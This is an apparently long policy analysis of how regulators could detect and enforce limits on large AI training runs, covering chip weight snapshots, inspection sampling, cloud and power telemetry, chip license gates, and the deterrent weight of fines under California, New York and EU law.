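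The firmware takes its snapshots at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. It pauses the chip, copies the weights to the owner's storage and computes their hash. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server the regulator trusts. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the owner from presenting different ones later.

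In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. In a run on 100,000 chips, one of them would pause about every nine seconds, and each pause would delay the others because chips that train together wait for one another. A regulator could ask for fewer snapshots. If each chip took one every 33 days on average, the pauses would come about every 29 seconds, and about 95% of the chips would still have at least one snapshot by the end of a 100-day run.

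Snapshots would also help check the claim in the earlier example that 80,000 of a developer's chips were serving customers. A chip serving customers normally holds the same weights for days or weeks, whereas training keeps changing them.

The firmware would first have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Some AI chips also do work that involves no AI model, such as climate modeling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, so he would exempt some chips at first, and the scheme would prove nothing about those chips.

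### Checking a training transcript

A transcript contains the training code and settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector picks a few stretches between saved copies, repeats only those, and checks that each one ends close to the next saved copy. The inspector can't expect an exact match, because tiny differences between chips add up.

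The idea comes from proof-of-learning, a method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. Shavit needs a stronger one, which he leaves as an open problem, because the developer in his scenario knows the true transcript and might use more compute to forge a transcript than to do the run itself.

He does suggest some rules that would make forgery harder. Developers would have to start every run from random weights that an inspector can reproduce. They would also have the chip log a hash of their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights a later snapshot will record. It isn't clear how developers could commit to their data in advance for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during the run.

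Developers wouldn't have to show the regulator their data or weights. The check would run on a separate cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and the regulator would learn only whether the transcript passed. But developers would have to keep transcripts for small runs too, since an inspector who sees one slice of a run can't tell how large the whole run was.

A domestic regulator could probably skip most of this procedure. If a snapshot matched none of a company's declared models, the regulator could ask the company what the snapshot was and check the answer against the company's code and job records. Shavit's transcripts have to be enough to convince a rival government that can't make those checks.

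### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Let f be the share of a developer's chips that took part in an illegal run. A randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − f of not being one of them. If inspectors choose n chips, the chance that they miss the run every time is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a developer with a million H100s uses 29,000 of them for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Then f is 0.029, and one inspection has a 97.1% chance of missing the run. The chance that 100 inspections all miss it is 0.971^100, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. Raising that to 99% takes 157 inspections.

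The required number depends mainly on the share of chips in the run, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet as such:

| Chips on the register | Chips in a 100-day run | Share | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29,000 | 29% | 9 |
| 1 million H100s | 29,000 | 2.9% | 102 |
| 1 million H100s, run of only 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.29% | 1,032 |
| 250,000 Rubin chips, 16-bit | 7,200 | 2.9% | 103 |
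| 250,000 Rubin chips, 4-bit | 830 | 0.33% | 901 |

Shavit's own figures imply about 600 inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP when the owner has a million chips. The example above needs 79 inspections per 100 days, or about 290 a year, for the same chance. The estimates differ mainly because Shavit assumes chips run at peak speed, so the illegal run occupies fewer of them. At a realistic 40% utilization, the developer needs more chips or more time, which makes the run easier for inspectors to find.

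A developer does little to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. If it used half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection would be half as likely to find one of them, but there would be time for twice as many inspections. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to watch ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

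The 95% figure rests on several assumptions:

- The regulator picks chips at random, and the developer can't swap in others. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register.
- Every chip in the run has stored a snapshot. At Shavit's rate this is nearly certain after 100 days, and about 95% likely after 30.
- The snapshot shows a violation. A run of exactly 10^26 FLOP crosses the threshold only at the very end, so nearly all of its snapshots come from a model that was still below it. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the threshold. A regulator that wants to catch smaller ones has to aim at half the legal figure.
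- The register is complete. If the run took place on unregistered chips, the chance of detection is zero, however many registered ones the inspectors visit.

Chips could also send their hashes to the regulator over the network. The regulator could then compare every snapshot with the declared models instead of sampling. Shavit thinks remote reports might be enough to deter most owners. He wants physical visits so that inspectors can look for signs of tampering by a very capable owner.

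### Who has the chips?

Shavit's register would start at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Each company that handled a chip would record its transfer to the next, until the chip reached a data center. After that, the chip's owner would report if it was sold or lost.

Nobody has a full list of the millions of AI chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If those 3.4 million chips were all H100s, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need fewer than 1% of them.

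Inspectors could also use satellites to look for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find those above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site just below that size would take about 290 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Satellites would therefore help much more with the American threshold than with the European one.

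Koopmanschap and Barten are writing about treaties, where a government may be hiding the building. A domestic regulator can require owners to register and can ask chip sellers, electricity companies and planning offices about anyone who hasn't. It could also exempt small owners, because a company with fewer than about 3,200 H100s couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, even if the chips ran at their 16-bit peak the whole time. Such a company could still rent more chips, so the regulator would need rental records as well.

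### What cloud companies and utilities already know

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. If the developer rents its chips, the compute provider bills it for those hours. Ansari lists what providers already collect for billing and fraud detection: the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. He rates these records as usable now. A regulator could use them to tell that a customer had enough computing to train a large model, but not whether it trained one, since serving a popular product can take as many hours.

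Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim to use this information without looking at a customer's code or data. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. The regulator could then ask the customer what it was doing.

This only works if the provider knows who the customer is. Otherwise one developer could spread its computing across several accounts and keep each total modest. Banks must already identify their customers, and Ansari discusses similar rules for large-scale compute. Providers would check who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it, and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 executive order included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

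When a developer owns its data centers, a regulator has no outside provider to ask, but it could check electricity use. A run on 29,000 H100s would use about 70 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, at about 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips. Consumption on that scale would reveal an unregistered data center. It would be much less useful for finding an undeclared run at a company already known to have a million chips, which would be using a great deal of electricity anyway.

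### Can software recognize training?

Older classifiers could recognize training fairly well when nobody was trying to fool them. Ansari cites some that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity. But a provider that checked every job would get mostly false alarms. If ten of 10,000 jobs were large training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 500 other jobs. The provider would do better to check only customers who had already used several million chip-hours.

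Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when users disguise it. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings doesn't slow the chip or expose code or data. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, though it mistook about 3% of other work for training.

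The researchers then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Its accuracy averaged about 95% on new disguises. It did worst when the evader had studied how it worked, and caught only 43–87% of the training in that case. Work spread over several GPUs was easier to recognize, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging for detecting large runs. But the biggest machines in the study had eight GPUs, and a run on 29,000 could look different.

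Rahman and Tajdari stress that the results hold only if nobody can forge the readings. A cloud company can often meet that condition today, because it controls the machine and the customer controls only the programs on it. The condition fails if the customer rents whole servers and runs the system software itself, or if a developer owns its chips. The regulator would then need signed readings, which current chips don't provide.

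### Measuring from outside the chip

With an outside sensor, a regulator doesn't have to trust the owner's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test of this on a single H200 chip. The researchers clamped a probe around its power cables and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mostly because the chip briefly draws less power when it updates the weights.

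The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three but not on that one. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for it. A real evader would presumably choose a disguise that no rule covered. The method also needs a probe on every chip the regulator wants to watch.

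One meter for a whole building would be far easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

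Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. The strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection software caught 87% of the runs. In a test with a small model, this disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same quality, so a company trying to save money would be unlikely to choose it.

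However, the power readings in this study were simulated. The method also looks for training in a building that is supposed to be used for something else, but many developers would be allowed to train. If a building already hosts a declared run, the meter will show a training rhythm whether or not an undeclared run is next to it. Batteries that smooth a building's power use could also remove the signal, and an operator might install them to benefit the electricity grid.

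Total energy use is a poor guide to the amount of computation. The same three researchers measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100, an older chip, and found that it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A verifier who sees only the energy total can't tell a few high-energy operations from many low-energy ones.

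They calculated how much hidden work could escape notice. Two limits apply, and the lower one counts:

- Energy: the hidden work can use only as much energy as the verifier would accept as part of the declared work.
- Time: the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast, so the remaining 58% of the time has room for hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity, and the energy limit doesn't rule them out. A real developer might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule that the researchers constructed hid 41%. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the limit to 5.9%.

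If the 5.9% figure held for a fleet of 100,000 H100s, it would come to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, five times the EU threshold. A power meter may provide good evidence that training took place, but it can't replace an operation count.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tries a different approach: sending a chip a puzzle and timing its answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy. On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-center GPU, answers slowed down when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model slowed them further. The paper also describes a memory test, in which the regulator places random data in the chip's memory and later asks for a calculation that uses it. If another program has pushed the data out, the chip has to fetch it back, which delays the answer.

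These tests work without trusted firmware, but they show only that a chip is busy. A chip serving customers would also be slow to solve the puzzles. The tests could help check chips that an owner describes as idle, though frequent puzzles would use power and computing time.

### Runs spread over several providers or sites

Shavit's scheme works almost as well when a developer spreads a run over several of its own data centers, because inspectors choose from all of an owner's registered chips, wherever they are.

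A run is harder to find when it is spread over several owners or providers. Suppose ten companies with a million H100s each contributed 2,900 chips to a secret run. Inspecting 100 chips at one company would have only a 25% chance of finding the run. To bring the chance back to about 95%, the regulator would have to inspect 100 chips at each of the ten companies. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one large owner for this purpose.

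Ten rival companies are unlikely to conspire, but one developer might well rent from several cloud companies, often for ordinary reasons such as price or a shortage of chips. If it rented 6,000 H100s from each of five providers for 100 days, each provider would see about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the American threshold. A provider whose first warning was due at a quarter of the threshold would never issue one. Ansari notes that classifiers also become less accurate when a provider sees only part of a run.

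The regulator could estimate a customer's total compute by collecting from every large provider a short monthly report that lists each customer's verified owner, the type of chip and the hours used. The five reports would add up to about 10^26 FLOP, which would give the regulator a reason to contact the customer. The providers are competitors, so it helps that they wouldn't have to share anything with one another.

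The sum would include serving customers and many small experiments, so it would flag plenty of innocent companies. A classifier would narrow the list. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators can detect split runs if each provider can recognize training on its own chips. Network records would also help, because heavy, regular traffic between a customer's chips at two providers would suggest that the chips were being used for the same model.

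A provider's report doesn't cover chips that the developer owns. The regulator would have to add those from the register, and it would miss chips rented abroad unless foreign providers reported too.

### Would a large company hide a whole run?

A company with thousands of staff would find it hard to hide a large training run. Tens of thousands of H100s working for 100 days would appear in its budget, job scheduler and power bills. Engineers would have to keep the run going through frequent hardware failures, managers would have to explain why so many chips weren't available for other work, and any of these people could report the run.

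The company would also gain little from hiding the run. Companies train large models mainly to sell them, and a new product would prompt the regulator to ask which training run it came from. To avoid a legal duty, the company could more easily declare the run and understate its size, as in the earlier example. If somebody noticed, it could blame an accounting error, an excuse it would not have for leaving out a run on 29,000 chips.

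An undeclared run is more plausible if the company never releases the model. The company might train a large teacher model for internal use, or start a run before its license arrives and call the first weeks an experiment. Many employees would know about such a run, but it would go unreported because the company's lawyers had interpreted the rules loosely. Snapshots could expose it, but so could requiring developers to list every job above a certain size, whatever its purpose, and checking that the listed jobs account for the chip-hours.

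Faster chips make an undeclared run easier to hide. A small team could probably operate a dozen Rubin racks without attracting attention, and with 4-bit arithmetic those racks could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A company's most advanced models would still need far more, so a secret run of this size would be less worrying than one was in 2023.

A chip register and provider reports seem well worth having for domestic reporting and licensing, and they need no new hardware. Firmware that takes weight snapshots is much harder to justify, because it would mainly catch a large company attempting something it could achieve more cheaply and safely in other ways.

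## Should a chip block an unlicensed run or only record it?

A chip that counts, signs and logs its operations can help a regulator find an unlicensed training run, but it doesn't stop the run. A license gate would, by making the chip slow down or stop unless it holds a valid permit. Researchers have designed several such gates, mostly to disable smuggled chips or enforce treaties. They fit domestic licensing poorly because most of them license a chip, while the law would license a training run.

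### Offline licensing

Offline licensing permits a chip to do a set amount of work, after which it needs a new license. The chip doesn't have to be online, because its owner can carry the license to it as a small file. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block a command to switch the chip off, so the license has to expire on its own.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that would need only new firmware on chips like the H100:

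1. To get licenses, the owner sends the regulator its chips' ID numbers, by email or through a website. The regulator signs a file for each chip with the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles.
2. Before using a license, the chip checks the signature, its own ID, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It permanently records the number, then subtracts from the allowance as it works.
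3. The owner can store several licenses on the chip so that one follows another without a pause. To prevent stockpiling, the regulator can demand signed proof that the chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.
4. When the allowance reaches zero and no unused license remains, the chip refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, enough to run an H100 at full speed for a little over six days. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would need about 1.6 million such licenses. The chip could burn a fuse to mark each used license, but it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With six-day licenses, 100 fuses would last less than two years. For them to last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days.

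Ansari describes a 2024 scheme from RAND, an American research organization, that slows a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires, instead of stopping it. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would do the work of 1,000 and need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The owner could still save its files and move its work elsewhere. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock functions on Intel's chips. O'Gara and colleagues write that a gate could restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

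### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker who bypassed a single firmware check could use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. The block has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license, and falls by one with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip, which makes the chip's results useless.

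A block renews its allowance by generating a random number for the regulator to sign. It then checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The random number prevents old licenses from being reused.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Keeping them licensed would be the bigger burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need 200 million licenses a day, or about 2,300 a second. Automated servers could manage this, but any long interruption in licensing would stop the cluster.

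Petrie designed the blocks to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips and, if possible, an attack by a hostile state. A developer that wants to comply is very unlikely to attempt anything like this.

### Operating licenses

Petrie and colleagues propose that a guarantee processor require an operating license only for certain actions, such as training above a compute threshold, or for one particular run that the regulator has signed. A developer might receive the license after passing an audit. If the license lapsed, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a list of things it may always do, such as working in a small cluster or running an approved model.

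Petrie and Aarne describe how such a gate could act when chips form a cluster. Before a chip sends data to others, its guarantee processor submits the list of recipients to the regulator's system. The system returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys, possibly with a limit on time or bandwidth. The guarantee processor then encrypts the chip's data so only the approved recipients can read it.

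| | Firmware license | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the permit covers | Clock cycles on one chip | Operations in one block | A type of work, a cluster or a single run |
| How the owner renews it | A new file for each chip | A signed reply to each block's random number | A new approval from the regulator |
| What happens at expiry | The chip stops, or drops to 1% in RAND's scheme | Each block stops its part of the chip | The chip can do only baseline work |

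### A licensed chip can train an unlicensed model

Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles because it only has to switch chips on or off. That is enough against a smuggler, who has no right to use the chips at all, but a domestic developer uses its chips for lawful work all year. A million H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If the regulator licenses them all for that period to let the developer serve its customers, it also licenses enough computation for 35 secret runs of 10^26 FLOP.

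Smaller allowances wouldn't solve this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes "FLOP caps" that halt a chip when it reaches a limit, but warns that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay below the cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a million chips uses only 10^20 FLOP per chip, which is less than three days' work. A cap low enough to prevent the run would halt all the company's chips about every three days.

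The permit therefore has to cover a particular piece of work. It could name the training software, but researchers change their code often and would need a new permit each time. Petrie suggests future work on licenses that allow computation only with particular model weights. Such licenses would suit a finished model serving customers better than a training run, which changes the weights at every step.

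Another option is to license the size of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on how many other chips each chip may exchange data with. Only the regulator could raise it. Serving a model to customers takes fairly small groups of chips, so a low cap would mostly affect training. It could keep an unlicensed company from assembling a large cluster. But a leading developer would have the cap lifted for its declared runs and could then train an undeclared model on the same cluster. Training methods that need less communication between chips also weaken the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

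A gate would match the law best if it acted on the model's total training compute. With compute receipts, the guarantee processors could refuse to combine results that would take a model past 10^26 FLOP unless the developer had a license for that run. In the earlier example of a false report, training would stop on the 29th day regardless of what the developer had reported.

However, the gate would have to apply the legal counting rules correctly and without help. The run in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^26 with recomputation, so it would need no license under a 10^26 threshold if the law excluded recomputation. A gate that counted every operation would still stop it five-sixths of the way through. If the chips only kept a log, an auditor could correct the count while the run continued.

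### When would a record come too late?

Supporters of blocking unlicensed runs argue that licensing rules need a way to prevent violations. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that nobody has a credible way around those rules. A log lets a regulator punish a developer, but only after the model has been trained. Somebody may have copied its weights by then, and a fine won't recover the copies. A developer might also decide that the model is worth more than the fine.

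These are good arguments against relying on a log that an auditor reads once a year, but they are weaker if the chips send signed totals every day. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator would have about four weeks to ask what the chips were doing and order the developer to stop. Faster chips shorten this period. At 40% utilization, 100,000 Rubin chips would need about a week with 16-bit numbers, 40 hours with 8-bit numbers and 20 hours with 4-bit numbers. A developer using 4-bit numbers could therefore pass the threshold between two daily reports.

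Crossing the threshold doesn't cause harm by itself, though. A developer with that many chips would normally keep training for weeks, then test the model before using it widely. The regulator could also require notice before any very large job begins, which would give it more time than faster reporting would.

Even an immediate order is useless if the developer ignores it. Petrie and colleagues argue for automatic enforcement mainly by citing terrorist groups that don't care about punishment and states strong enough to resist it, but a domestic company does care about punishment and isn't strong enough to resist it.

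Gates might also be useful in a sudden emergency. Petrie imagines a leading lab discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can design biological weapons. If every AI chip needed frequent licenses, a regulator could stop renewing them and halt training at many companies within days, including companies it knew little about. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" for this reason. Within one country, an emergency order to the largest developers and cloud companies would have much of the same effect without shutting down customer services, if the companies obeyed.

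Supporters of gates could also point to waiting periods like the one in Amodei's outline, which a gate could in principle enforce by keeping the new model from running until a set date. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a related mechanism, model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body holds the key needed to release them. But they note that locking doesn't prevent misuse by the lab that trained the model, since researchers can still run it on the lab's authorized chips.

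Amodei's rule would restrict only one use of the model, building its successor. Customers might use the same model to write software during the waiting period, and a chip can't tell their requests from those of a researcher working on the next model. Dated records of the finished weights and of who had access to them would be better evidence of a violation. A gate could enforce a simpler rule that nobody may use the model until the waiting period ends, but that would also delay safety testing.

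### What does a false stop cost?

A false stop on the 100,000-chip cluster would waste 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If a chip rented for $3 an hour, each day would cost $7.2 million. A one-day stop would also delay a 100-day run by 1%, and the developer would have to repeat any work done since the last saved copy. If the chips were serving customers, those customers would lose service.

Isolated license failures would hardly matter. If one in 100,000 of the run's 1.6 million license renewals failed, there would be 16 extra interruptions in 100 days. Hardware failures already interrupt a cluster of this size about 4,800 times in the same period.

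A failure that affects every chip at once would be much worse. The regulator's license server might go down, or a firmware update might contain a mistake. Licenses issued together would also run out together. Some tamper protections could add to the problem. Petrie suggests that a security block could reset its allowance to zero when it detects a suspicious change in voltage, but an ordinary power disturbance might trigger that reset in thousands of blocks.

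Petrie's main remedy for a network outage is to make licenses last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. But a gate with such long licenses can't stop a run quickly, because a developer can keep training for just as long after the regulator refuses a renewal. In six days, 100,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

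Logs avoid most of this trade-off. If the regulator's server goes down for a day, the chips keep working and send their reports the next day.

Logging may also require less redesign than blocking, depending on how each is done. Security blocks would require a new chip, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate its physical layout and that a flaw in them might block lawful use. A firmware license might need no new hardware, but a secure meter probably would, even though it only records. Logging is clearly the easier choice only if the regulator accepts readings from the counters that chips already have.

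### Who holds the keys?

Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several organizations to sign each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions are sensible, but logs need them less, because someone who stole a log's signing key could forge reports but couldn't turn off a data center.

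The regulator itself could also abuse a gate, even if nothing were stolen. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules on the chips can easily exert great power over how people use them. A government might delay licenses for a company that had criticized it, and each day of delay would cost the company millions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar danger between rival blocs of countries, in which the bloc that designs the licensing mechanism could hide flaws in it and later use them to restrict the other's chips. The baseline ruleset is a partial safeguard, because it would allow some work whatever the regulator decided. It would have to be almost free of mistakes, though, since the regulator couldn't reliably make owners install a corrected version.

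NVIDIA opposes hardware gates outright. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that NVIDIA's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. It calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure, and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the statement in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

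The statement's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found basic flaws in it. NVIDIA prefers optional monitoring and repair software that customers knowingly use and control.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but its argument about a single point of failure is still strong. Its objection to secrecy is easier to answer, because it concerns controls that disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. A licensing law would be public, and owners would know when their licenses expired. CNAS, which favors operating licenses, argues that they need no secret back door and resemble the product keys that unlock commercial software. CNAS would apply them mainly to data-center AI chips, which would exclude most of the hospital scanners and traffic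 systems that NVIDIA says depend on its products.

Chip makers have also chosen to restrict their own products. Intel has sold licenses that unlock parts of its chips. Petrie notes that NVIDIA introduced restrictions on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which had to distinguish one type of work from another. Neither example gave a government control of a customer's whole data center, so a person can consistently accept both and still oppose a regulator's off-switch.

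### Gates outside the chip

A domestic regulator could require companies that rent out computing time to block unlicensed runs. Ansari reports that cloud companies already routinely suspend accounts and limit how many accelerators a customer can use. A provider could ask for a license number before renting out enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and suspend the account if the license turned out to be false. If the provider made a mistake, an employee could restore the account without waiting for the chips to accept new permits. These checks would cover only rented chips, and a customer could move to a provider abroad.

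A developer with its own chips could enforce the license through its job scheduler. The scheduler could reject any job above a certain size that had no license number, and pause a licensed job when it reached its approved compute total. The permission would then apply to the training job, which is what the law regulates, and customer services would keep running.

The developer's engineers could switch this gate off, split the run into smaller jobs or label it as something else. Petrie and Aarne note that developers could likewise avoid a software interface that blocks non-compliant work by using other software. The regulator would still have to compare the scheduler's records with the chips' signed totals. But anyone who wanted to start an unlicensed run would have to get past a check whose purpose was obvious, which would be hard to explain later as an accounting error. This is probably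 a considerable deterrent for a compliance-minded developer.

The regulator can also ask for alerts before a run reaches its limit. The warnings that Egan and Heim proposed at fractions of a legal threshold would also work for the total in a license. The 100,000-chip cluster would trigger them on this schedule:

| Share of the limit | No license, limit of 10^26 FLOP | License for 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
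|---|---|---|
| 25% | Day 7 | Day 22 |
| 50% | Day 14 | Day 43 |
| 80% | Day 23 | Day 69 |
| 100% | Day 29 | Day 87 |

A licensed developer that expected to train for 100 days would learn on day 69 that it was going to exceed its total, and would have more than two weeks to ask for an extension. If an unlicensed run triggered an alert on day 14, the regulator would have about two weeks to find out what it was.

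The alerts have to allow for measurement error. If the meter read 30% too low, an alert set at 80% of the limit would arrive when the true total was already 14% above the limit, while one set at 50% would arrive at about 71% of it. Early alerts will sometimes be false, but checking one takes a phone call, whereas a false stop idles the whole cluster.

### Which duties need a gate?

Reporting requirements don't need a mechanism that blocks runs, because a regulator can correct a late or inaccurate report afterward. A law that requires approval before training does need one that prevents unapproved runs from starting by default. For domestic companies, a check in the job scheduler or cloud account could do this, with signed totals and early alerts to detect a bypass. If the regulator ordered a developer to stop work on one dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, a license on the chips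 would be the wrong tool, because withholding it would also stop every other job on them.

Gates on the chips make more sense when the owner shouldn't be using the chips at all. That could apply to stolen or smuggled chips, or to a company that keeps training after a court orders it to stop. Gates might also help enforce a general pause on large training runs, because a company that broke the pause could gain a long lead over those that observed it. But chips that serve customers would have to keep working during a pause, so the regulator would need a gate that limits cluster size or acts on each model's total training compute, and a firmware license that counts clock cycles does neither.

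## How far can courts, audits and whistleblowers replace hardware?

A compliance-minded developer files a false report only if it expects to gain from it. Meters and signed logs make false reports easier to detect, but so do auditors, prosecutors and employees who might talk, and a government can use these people without waiting for new chips. They could probably replace most of the hardware for large runs at well-known companies, but only if penalties were much heavier than those American states now impose. They are far less useful for deciding whether a run was slightly above or below 10^26 FLOP.

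### When does cheating pay?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in a 1968 paper, later reprinted in a book as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about money, this means:

cheating pays if gain > chance of detection × total sanction

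Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million by skipping a license and releasing its model months earlier. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the total sanction must exceed $400 million for cheating to lose money on average. If the chance is 10%, the sanction must exceed $2 billion.

This calculation lets the developer keep the $200 million even when it gets caught. If the regulator finds the run early enough to stop it, the developer loses the gain too, and a smaller sanction is enough:

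| Chance of detection | Sanction needed if the developer keeps the gain | Sanction needed if it loses the gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 25% | $800 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $222 million | $22 million |

In the formula, doubling the sanction deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Doubling the sanction is cheaper, since legislators only have to change a number, whereas better detection requires inspectors or equipment. But Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Fines also have practical limits, since a company can't pay more than it owns and a judge may hesitate to ruin one over a false number in a filing.

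### Fines of $1 million

American state fines are tiny compared with $400 million. California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original caps were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted New York's lower figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

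| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | $500,000, then $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $150 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion |

Fines for several violations could add up. Suppose a company hides its only frontier model for a year, and a court fines it separately for the missing safety framework, the missing release report and four missing quarterly summaries. The fines would total at most $6 million in California and $16 million in New York. Even New York's original limits would have allowed only $160 million, less than half of what the example requires.

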